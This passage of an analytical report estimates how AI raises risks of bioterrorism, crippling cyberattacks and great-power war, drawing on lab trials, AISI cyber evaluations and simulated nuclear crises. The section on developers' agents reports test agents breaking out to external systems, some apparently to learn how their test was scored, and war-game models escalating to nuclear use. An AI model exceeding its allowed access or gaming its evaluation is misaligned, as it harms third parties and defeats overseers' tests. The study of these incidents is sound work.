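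These rates are the weakest part of the model. Righetti's estimate for the biologists has a hundredfold range, from 0.03 to 3 per million, and he found little evidence to narrow it. For one well-known poison, public records imply about one American incident every three years, but some specialists he interviewed put the true rate above ten a year. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the disagreement behind such numbers. David Manheim, who founded a group that studies long-term risks, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and the few who do rarely have the skill. Anthropic's Dario Amodei fears that there may be many people who would kill millions if it were easy. Laboratory trials of people's skill can't settle this disagreement because they don't measure intent.

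Righetti's full report gives his own estimate as a rise in risk from 0.15% to 1.0%. It gives the median estimate of its eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five superforecasters, as a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a web page on the work from his employer, GovAI, gives 0.1% to 0.6% as his own conclusion. The page is undated, so it isn't clear which version came later. The figures of 0.15% and 1.0% are the better ones to cite as his, since the full report derives them step by step. The difference between the two sets is much smaller than the uncertainty within each estimate. His 90% range for the risk with AI runs from 0.15% to about 13%.

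Righetti's estimates look close to the survey's, but the two aren't independent, because he is also an author of the survey and used some of its answers to set or check his own values. The estimates also describe different events. His cover a smaller death toll, which should make the risk higher than the survey's, and a narrower list of culprits, which should make it lower.

### A trial with novices

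Both estimates depend on how much AI would help someone doing laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble parts of the process of making a virus. The staff who judged their results didn't know which group anyone was in.

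Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference of one person.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could change the main result.

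People with AI did better on four of the five separate tasks and also got further through the intermediate steps. The clearest gap was in cell culture, where 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of people without AI. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and a modest reduction in success, but the model gives an 86% chance that AI helps.

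At the top of the model's range, AI multiplies the rate of success on the three core tasks together by 2.35. That would raise it from 6.6% without AI to about 15.5%, a gain of about nine percentage points. Righetti's threshold is a gain of ten points on a harder test, in which people would have to complete the whole process. So mid-2025 AI models had probably not crossed it, but they were close enough that a better one could.

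The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't need to find materials or hide what they were doing. But it was perhaps harder in others, since they had only eight weeks, could work on the tasks only during the sessions, and had four hours of training in how to use AI. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although showing a model a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do.

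### How the forecasters reacted

After the trial began but before its results were public, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, perhaps because people who have done such work for years forget how hard it is to learn.

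The same people estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak, whether from an accident or an attack, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. Their median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. They gave these estimates after o3 had matched the virologists, which is a further reason to doubt that the test result alone justifies 1.5%. But the two panels had different members, and some of the later group may not have known about o3.

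Three months later, 65 of the 77 saw the results of the trial and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, thirty kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change is small for a result that surprised most of them, but it seems reasonable because the trial covered one kind of attacker and models that would be out of date by 2028.

The forecasters also said how a stronger result would change their estimates. If a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median forecast would rise to 0.7% per year. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. The table lists these answers with the earlier estimates, all as annual chances.

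| Estimate | Event | Lower AI capability | Higher AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Over 100,000 deaths, human-caused | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Righetti | At least 10,000 deaths, lone attackers | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's reviewers | At least 10,000 deaths, lone attackers | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Parry and colleagues, if 25% of novices succeed with AI | At least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage | 0.3% | 0.7% |

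The estimates in the last column are about two to seven times those in the column before it. The factor of two that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used for engineered pandemics is at the low end of this range. But every figure in the last column is for a capability that AI might reach. Judging by the trial, the models of mid-2025 had raised the risk by much less, and possibly not at all.

### What mid-2025 models cannot tell us

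There appears to be no published trial of this kind with 2026 models. A good trial takes far longer than the time between model releases. One of the people who ran the trial writes in a post for METR (2026) that four frontier models came out while it was in progress. He calls the result a snapshot and proposes running new trials about every six months. He also says that nobody yet knows whether trials like this overstate or understate AI's real-world effects.

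Whether newer models would do better depends partly on why the older ones helped so little. If the main obstacle was a lack of tacit skill, a smarter chatbot might not change much. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that another obstacle was the models' frequent wrong advice, which novices had no way to recognise. The advice has become more accurate since mid-2025, and a 2026 model correctly answered a question that an older model got wrong.

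This makes the trial less reassuring. Better models can fix bad advice, so a repeat of the trial might well find a larger effect. That is still an inference from transcripts, because nobody has checked whether novices who get the better advice succeed more often. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only slow improvement, with a median prediction that 7% of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

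Forecasters have erred in both directions. They expected models to take years to match the virologists, but it took months. They then expected mid-2025 models to help novices far more than they did. These errors suggest that test scores are less closely related to usefulness in the lab than most people assumed, and they are a reason not to put much trust in either the 11% or the more alarming numbers.

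Novices using LLMs scored about half as well on the virology test as the latest models did alone. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts scored an average of 22% on portions of the test, novices with the help of LLMs scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. Some of the gap between the novices and the models might close as people get used to working with AI, even if the models stopped improving.

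In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to make biological weapons. These precautions show that the companies' own tests were no longer conclusive, not that anyone had observed the models giving such help. Inconclusive results are about what one would expect once models were beating experts on most biology tests.

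Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document released with the model, provides more direct evidence from a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans and protocols. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a statistically significant difference, though even the best plans were not fully workable. The result comes from the developer and concerns only work on paper. But trained biologists can tell good advice from bad, so they may gain more from AI than novices do. There seems to be no comparable laboratory trial of trained biologists. According to METR's post, such trials are likely to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new.

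Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the net effect of present chatbots on biological risk relatively limited, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of an analysis that the *New York Times* published in September 2026. Guerra says that getting information out of a model is one small step towards an attack, and that technical, practical and motivational barriers remain at every later stage. She adds that the risk is very hard to test from beginning to end, so researchers have to rely on snapshots of single steps. If several of the steps are hard, a large gain at one of them may change the overall risk very little, while a modest gain at all of them may change it a lot.

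### Larger epidemics

None of these estimates is for a disaster big enough to end AI development. A disaster that plausibly could would have to kill at least hundreds of times as many people as the survey's threshold of 100,000, and probably thousands of times as many. The LEAP questions on catastrophe use a death toll of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people.

Righetti gives the most detailed estimates of how many people such an epidemic would kill. Nobody has deliberately caused an epidemic of this kind, so he uses the record of natural ones as a guide. His central estimate is that an epidemic that passes 10,000 deaths kills about 2.5 million people in total, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Most of the historical estimates he compares give averages between 1 million and 4.5 million, but much of that comes from a small chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million.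 Without those epidemics, the averages fall to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. These very large epidemics matter most for whether transformative AI gets built, but the record contains very few of them.

The forecasters Righetti consulted, especially the subject experts, thought that a human-caused epidemic with over 100 million deaths was far less likely than the record of natural epidemics since 1600 implies. He suggests that a virus that deadly may be much harder to design than to get by chance from nature. But attackers who want to kill as many people as possible would avoid the mildest viruses, so the smallest outbreaks would be less common among human-caused epidemics than in the natural record.

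Older forecasts differ widely on what share of these epidemics would kill more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people. In the 2022 forecasts that Clancy used, superforecasters put the chance of an engineered pandemic that large at 0.04% a year up to 2030, and specialists put it at 0.18%. Compared with the 0.3% that Williams and colleagues' experts gave for more than 100,000 deaths, the superforecasters' estimate implies that about one such epidemic in eight would kill more than 80 million people, and the specialists' estimate implies that more than half would. These ratios are rough because the surveys asked different people about slightly different events, but a share above half is hard to reconcile with Righetti's range, in which epidemics that large are rare exceptions.

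The chance of an epidemic that kills 800 million people depends heavily on the missing ratio. If AI has raised the yearly chance of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths to 1.5%, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes an epidemic three times rarer, the chance of one that kills 800 million is about 0.02% a year. If each tenfold increase makes it ten times rarer, the chance is about 0.0002% a year. These results differ about a hundredfold, whereas the gap between 0.3% and 1.5% that the surveys and the trial were meant to explain is fivefold.

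AI could change the size of epidemics as well as their number. Righetti estimates that epidemics would kill an average of 14,000 people a year if AI gave lone attackers laboratory and planning help, and 50,000 if it also helped them find new viruses. The *New York Times* analysis similarly distinguishes chatbots, which mostly convey existing knowledge, from newer models trained directly on genetic data, which can design sequences that don't exist in nature. These newer models would presumably be most useful to people who already have skill and equipment. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had blocked several people who may have been trying to turn pathogens into weapons, and some of the suspicious requests appear to have come from state laboratories. Righetti's estimates don't cover state programmes, which have resources that no lone attacker has, and the novice trial didn't measure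 how much AI would help them.

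## How much AI raises the risk of a crippling cyberattack or infrastructure failure

AI has improved much faster at breaking into computers than at helping novices in a laboratory, so weaker AI could probably cause a disastrous cyberattack more easily than an epidemic. A cyberattack is also easier to recover from, because engineers can restart a power station or reload a computer. Whether one could stop transformative AI being built depends mostly on how long recovery takes.

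### How a failure would spread

Electricity, communications and payments depend on one another. When the power fails, many mobile phone masts have only a few hours of battery, and card terminals need both electricity and a network. Petrol pumps and water pumps stop too. Hospital generators run out of fuel unless lorries bring more. Grid engineers need working communications to restart power stations in the right order, so a long blackout can make power harder to restore.

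On 28 April 2025 almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. Trains stopped between stations, mobile networks faded and many shops could take only cash. Investigators traced the blackout to rising voltage rather than an attack, and nearly everyone had electricity again by the next morning.

Software can cause an infrastructure failure without any attacker. In August 2003 a software fault disabled the alarms in an Ohio control room while power lines were failing, and the blackout that followed reached about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. An AI system that runs part of a network, or writes its software, could introduce a similar fault. If many operators rely on the same model, the same fault could appear in many places at once. AI's hacking ability has been measured well, but nobody seems to have measured how likely that is.

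### Why AI development is exposed

The largest AI data centres each use as much electricity as several hundred thousand homes, and few sites are big enough to train the most advanced models. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a sudden power cut would lose them some hours of work and stop training until the power returns. They also need the internet to sell access to their models, which helps pay for the next ones.

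Chip factories are more delicate, because an interruption can ruin partly made chips. Samsung's factory in Austin lost power during a winter storm in February 2021 and took more than a month to return to normal. In August 2018 a computer virus spread through TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which took about three days to recover. Both interruptions were expensive, but chip-making continued to advance.

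### How fast hacking ability has grown

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures their hacking ability by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months, which would make the tasks almost six times as long in a year instead of about three times.

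Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that AISI rates at eight hours or more, and succeeded on every attempt. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or nearly two years at 4.7 months each, but Sonnet 4.5 was less than a year old at the time.

Six long tasks is a small sample, and AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the whole set and relied on estimates for the rest. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, which makes results comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do. It says it is unclear whether the two models belong to a new, faster trend. The older trend looks fairly solid, since leaving out any single model keeps the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's separate results on software tasks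 imply 4.2 months.

A real attack requires many such tasks in sequence. AISI built a simulated company network, The Last Ones, to test this. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts.

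These results show that a model can carry out a long attack without human help once somebody has given it a way in. They don't show that it could do so unnoticed, because nobody was defending or watching either network, and the model lost nothing by setting off alarms. It is also hard to judge the danger from the success rates. A criminal who can try hundreds of neglected networks may not mind failing seven times in ten, but someone trying to stay hidden inside one power company may get only one chance.

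AISI then built a harder test, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted weakness, which it describes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, typically in about 15 hours and for $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

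Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many caveats to the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security team, cloud services or real users, and a set-up error let the models start further inside it than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI considers the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

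This is strong evidence that AI threatens organisations with ordinary security and nobody monitoring for attacks, which probably include many hospitals and small utilities. It is much weaker evidence that AI threatens a national grid operator with a good security team.

### When developers' own agents got out

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents accessed external systems without authorisation. The best documented is the July break-in at Hugging Face. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents took part, apparently to learn how their test was scored. OpenAI moved to contain the agents a few days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, once it had linked them to the attack.

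Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports a smaller case, in which Anthropic set up some of its tests wrongly and its models got into the systems of three real organisations. Harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, agents have also attacked the Australian health ministry and the websites of US government agencies.

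None of these incidents came near a catastrophe. The known harm was intrusions, clean-up work and some lost training time, since OpenAI and Anthropic paused part of their training afterwards. The incidents show that a dangerous attack can begin without a malicious person, which weakens the usual reassurance that few people want to cause a collapse. But these agents were pursuing narrow goals inside tests, and nothing suggests that any of them was trying to do lasting damage.

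### Attackers against defenders

AI helps people find weaknesses in software, which criminals can exploit and the software's owners can fix. The events of late 2026 offer some evidence for each side of the argument over which group benefits more.

People who think AI favours attackers can cite a run of break-ins. The NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September. On 22 October, the European Commission detected one that disrupted payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). In November, attackers disrupted the online services of Britain's welfare department and breached Canada's system for export permits. *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (Help Net Security, 2026) adds that Italy and Switzerland warned of autonomous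 AI attacks on critical infrastructure organisations.

Restrictions on AI models may hurt defenders. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) argues that models which refuse security questions slow down the teams responding to an attack, while attackers use tools without such limits. The argument comes from Cisco's security business, which sells protection against attacks, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that models had often refused requests from many defenders. OpenAI responded by giving vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Vetting takes time, though, and a small water company may never apply.

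The way these attacks worked gives some reason to think defenders can cope. The NCSC found that the weaknesses attackers exploited were not new, and that the tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the differences were speed, persistence and low cost. If so, familiar precautions still work, and Haigh says the necessary tools and standards already exist. AISI says defenders using recent models have reported significant advances in finding weaknesses. An organisation could in principle run an attack like the one on Zero Energy against its own network for a few hundred dollars, then fix whatever the model found.

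The damage was also limited. Britain's welfare department kept paying benefits and pensions, and Canada restored its permit system three days after discovering the breach. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports that the Commission had most of its applications back by 19 November, four weeks after the first signs of trouble. But these were government offices, and an attack on a power grid might do far more harm in a day.

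Much therefore depends on how quickly owners fix the weaknesses AI can find. Haigh wants this done within hours rather than days. A large software company may manage that, and AI will probably leave it safer. Power stations and waterworks often run equipment that is decades old and can't easily be taken out of service for an update, so attackers are likely to keep their advantage longest where a failure would do most damage. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that AI-powered malware will be used in a ransomware attack (one that disables systems until the victim pays) on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028.

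### What forecasters expect

In LEAP, cyberattacks and infrastructure errors ranked as the most likely causes of a major harm event by 2050. Military systems ranked above transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation. The public put the chance of such an event at 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters.

The threshold of fifty deaths is low. Researchers estimated that the 2003 blackout caused about ninety extra deaths in New York City alone. If an AI system had introduced the software fault involved, the blackout would have counted as a major harm event, even though almost everyone had power again within days. The alternative threshold is $100 billion of damage, about ten times the damage done by NotPetya, a 2017 attack that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and is often described as the costliest in history.

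The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel how much cybercrime would cost. The losses Americans reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The table gives the median expert's forecasts of these reported losses.

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
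| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Rapid progress therefore adds about 52% to forecast losses in 2031, and experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more with rapid progress. Even the rapid forecast implies slower growth than between 2022 and 2025, when losses rose by about 27% a year. At that rate, they would reach roughly $87 billion by 2031. The median expert may be too cautious, or may think that reported fraud rose for reasons that won't last.

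These forecasts are weak evidence about the risk of a collapse. Respondents expected much of the increase to come from deception, such as faked voices and messages tailored to each victim. Fraud takes victims' money but doesn't shut down power stations. A 52% rise in fraud could accompany a much larger rise in the risk of a crippling attack, or no rise at all. No survey seems to cover how much AI changes the yearly chance of a months-long national blackout, an estimate that a forecast of transformative AI would need.

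### How long recovery takes

Past failures give a rough idea of how long an interruption might last.

| Event | What happened | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers | Within six hours |
| United States and Canada, 2003 | A blackout reached about 50 million people | Mostly within two days |
| Colonial Pipeline, United States, 2021 | An attack led the owner to shut a major fuel pipeline | About a week |
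| CrowdStrike, worldwide, 2024 | A faulty security update crashed about 8.5 million computers | About ten days |
| Change Healthcare, United States, 2024 | An attack halted a large share of medical billing | Weeks to months |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | A hurricane wrecked the power grid | Up to eleven months |

To stop AI development, a cyberattack would have to spread as widely as the CrowdStrike failure and do as much physical damage as the storm that hit Puerto Rico. The CrowdStrike failure spread around the world within hours because so many organisations ran the same program, but recovery was quick because the computers themselves still worked. Restoring power in Puerto Rico took most of a year because the storm had brought down lines and towers, but the damage was local and crews came from the mainland to help.

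Cyberattacks can destroy machinery. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that was meant to hold back Iran's uranium enrichment. It ruined about a thousand centrifuges, but Iran replaced them within months and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. This is a single case, and Iran had spare machines, which a power grid might not have. Large transformers are often built to order and can take two years or more to arrive, so an attack that wrecked many at once could leave parts of a country without reliable electricity for years.

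Ukraine's experience suggests that even widespread damage to a country's grid would not end its electricity supply. Russia has bombarded Ukrainian power stations and substations since 2022, causing long rolling blackouts, but engineers have kept the grid working with equipment and power from neighbouring countries. If grids everywhere were damaged at once, neighbours could not provide this help. No modern country has lost power nationwide for many months, so nobody knows how many people would die as water, heating and medicine ran short.

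Shorter interruptions would delay transformative AI only slightly. If attacks shut down every AI developer for one month a year, the work would take about 9% longer, so a six-year wait would become about six and a half years. Ruining one power grid would cause a longer delay, but a permanent stop would need lasting damage in every country capable of building advanced AI. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals, and few of those groups would gain from a worldwide collapse. A cyberattack seems more likely to end AI development by starting a war or turning the public against AI than by breaking machines.

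Past recoveries may make future ones look easier than they would be, because most of the attackers struck only once. An AI system that costs a few hundred dollars to run could attack repeatedly while engineers were trying to rebuild. After hackers cut power in Ukraine in 2015, crews drove to the substations and switched it back on by hand. Utilities that save money by using AI to run their networks with fewer staff may no longer have enough people who know how to do this.

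## How much AI raises the risk of a great-power war

Missiles can destroy a chip factory that takes years to replace, so a war between great powers could set AI back much further than a cyberattack. The 2023 forecast gave a 40% chance of a severe war and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI, but most of that risk came from Taiwan and existed long before modern AI. AI could add to the risk of war by leading a state to attack a rival that is pulling ahead in AI, by misleading leaders during a crisis when used in military systems, or by changing the balance of forces so that striking first looks worthwhile.

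### Attacking the country in the lead

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They argued that states would threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed to endanger their survival, a standoff they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja defend the idea against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

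A government would attack to stop a rival's AI project only if it believed that the rival would soon have a decisive advantage, and that it could neither catch up nor protect itself. It would also need to know roughly how advanced the project was, have a weapon that could stop it, and fear retaliation less than the consequences of waiting.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, summarises the argument that the first country to build superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage. It could use superintelligence to build stronger AI and better cyberweapons, and so keep extending its lead. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, doubts that there will be a decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others. Discoveries would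 still need to be tested and new weapons manufactured, so an advantage in AI might take years to become a military one.

Mazarr accepts that a government might attack because it expects a sudden leap in AI, even if none is coming, but he finds little sign so far that governments expect one. American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. This is good evidence of current attitudes, but they could change quickly after a breakthrough.

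Judging a rival's progress would be difficult. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a government could miss a real advance, or it could mistake ordinary activity for a threat and sabotage a project needlessly. Only the second error makes war more likely. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned that under the proposal each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia, because nobody could say when the critical moment had arrived. Mazarr repeats this warning.

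A government that did decide to act could start with measures short of war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage that could escalate from cyberattacks and corrupting a model's training to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. Mazarr thinks the threat to destroy a rival's AI industry is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. His objection is weaker for chips, because the most important factories are close together in Taiwan, within range of Chinese missiles, although destroying them would also badly damage China's own economy.

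Threats of sabotage could also keep AI weak without a war, if both countries believed them and held back their own projects for as long as the standoff lasted. A permanent stop would take decades of reliable monitoring and restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja think stabilising measures are needed alongside the threats. Mazarr expects countries to hurry rather than hold back, because one that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then prevent the attack.

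Each of these steps might fail. If there is a 20% chance that one of the two governments comes to fear permanent defeat before transformative AI arrives, a 10% chance that it then uses force, and a 50% chance that force leads to a major war, the overall chance is 1%. These inputs are guesses, and a government that saw no other way to avoid permanent defeat might well use force more than one time in ten.

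Better protection of AI projects could lower both the temptation to attack them and the damage an attack would do. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and wants the United States to disperse, hide and defend its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* for an AI industry that could withstand an attack. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the race itself or the ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous. If the ambiguous period is, AI projects need protection before anyone knows how close AGI is.

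### AI in warning and command

AI could also help start a war that nobody planned. For this to happen, armed forces would have to use AI to interpret threats or recommend actions, the AI would have to be wrong or leave leaders too little time to question it, and leaders would have to act on its output. The other side would then have to see that action as a deliberate attack and respond.

Armed forces already use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support, according to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne expects it to play a larger part in choosing targets and judging how a crisis might escalate. Futurism, a technology news site, quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists as saying he knows of no standing Pentagon guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command and control. A senior official told Politico that the administration supports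 human control over nuclear weapons.

Human control may not be enough if the human relies on the machine. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, which leaves a president a few minutes to decide how to respond. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly suspected a fault, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. Someone in his position today might be less willing to overrule a system that had been right thousands of times and could produce a fluent explanation of its warning. But a better system might not have made the mistake.

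Rivalry may weaken the commitment to human control. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less power to withdraw them. That gives governments a reason to automate. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI itself won't start a nuclear war anytime soon. This seems right for systems with the authority to launch, since no country is known to have given a language model that authority, but it is less reassuring about the risk that AI gives bad advice.

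### Language models in simulated crises

Payne, a strategist at King's College London, tested how language models behave when they play national leaders in a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a contest over resources, a test of an alliance and a threat to a regime's survival.

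On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but no numbers showing how extreme they were. Some nuclear-level moves triggered an "accident" that pushed the action one to three steps higher, and the opponent was not told that this was unintended.

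In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for a battlefield. In 16 games, a player threatened a strategic strike, an attack on the other country's homeland. All-out nuclear attacks happened only three times, and in two of those, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action that the accident rule escalated. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated 25% of the time.

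GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. It lost every open-ended game against the other models, usually because it held back while they escalated. In games with a deadline it won 75% of the time, and its typical highest move rose from nuclear posturing to threatening a strategic strike. A military that tested such a model only in open-ended exercises might therefore think it far more cautious than it would be in a crisis with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

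These results are weak evidence about what governments would do. The rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, in proportion to the gap, so escalating helped a model win. Some prompts told players that an opportunity might not come again. The models had no citizens to lose, allies to consult or generals who might refuse an order. Real leaders have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, though Payne points out that the record is short and includes only the crises that ended well.

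Payne says nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. His study is better evidence about the advice a government might get from a language model, but even for that 21 games are few, and newer models may behave differently. Two earlier papers, from 2024, found similar tendencies in older models using simpler tests. In one, several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In the other, models were more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was worded.

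### A change in the balance of forces

Nuclear powers are reluctant to attack each other because the victim could still strike back. Submarines and mobile missile launchers are hard to find, so an attacker could not be sure of destroying them all. AI that combined data from satellites, underwater sensors and intercepted messages might find them. A government that feared this might launch early in a crisis, before it lost its weapons, or build many more.

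However, an attacker would need near-perfect success. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and AI gives its enemy a 90% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the enemy would sink all ten only 35% of the time, and a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. If the country had only two submarines at sea, the enemy would sink both 81% of the time. AI is therefore most likely to destabilise relations with countries that have small arsenals. China's arsenal is much smaller than America's or Russia's, but it is growing and includes many missiles on land.

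Mazarr thinks the danger of AI weapons that could disarm another country is not very great, for the same reasons he doubts a sudden leap. He wants to preserve the certainty of retaliation, which he considers the true source of nuclear peace during the Cold War. But even an imperfect system for detecting submarines could do harm if the other side overestimated it, because a frightened government can't safely test whether its submarines are still hidden.

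AI in conventional weapons could raise or lower the risk of war. Cheap drones that find their own targets might help Taiwan sink an invasion fleet, which would make invasion less attractive. But China has much more manufacturing capacity and could build more of them. If Chinese leaders expected Taiwan's defences to improve faster than their own forces, they would also have a reason to invade sooner.

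### Talks between Washington and Beijing

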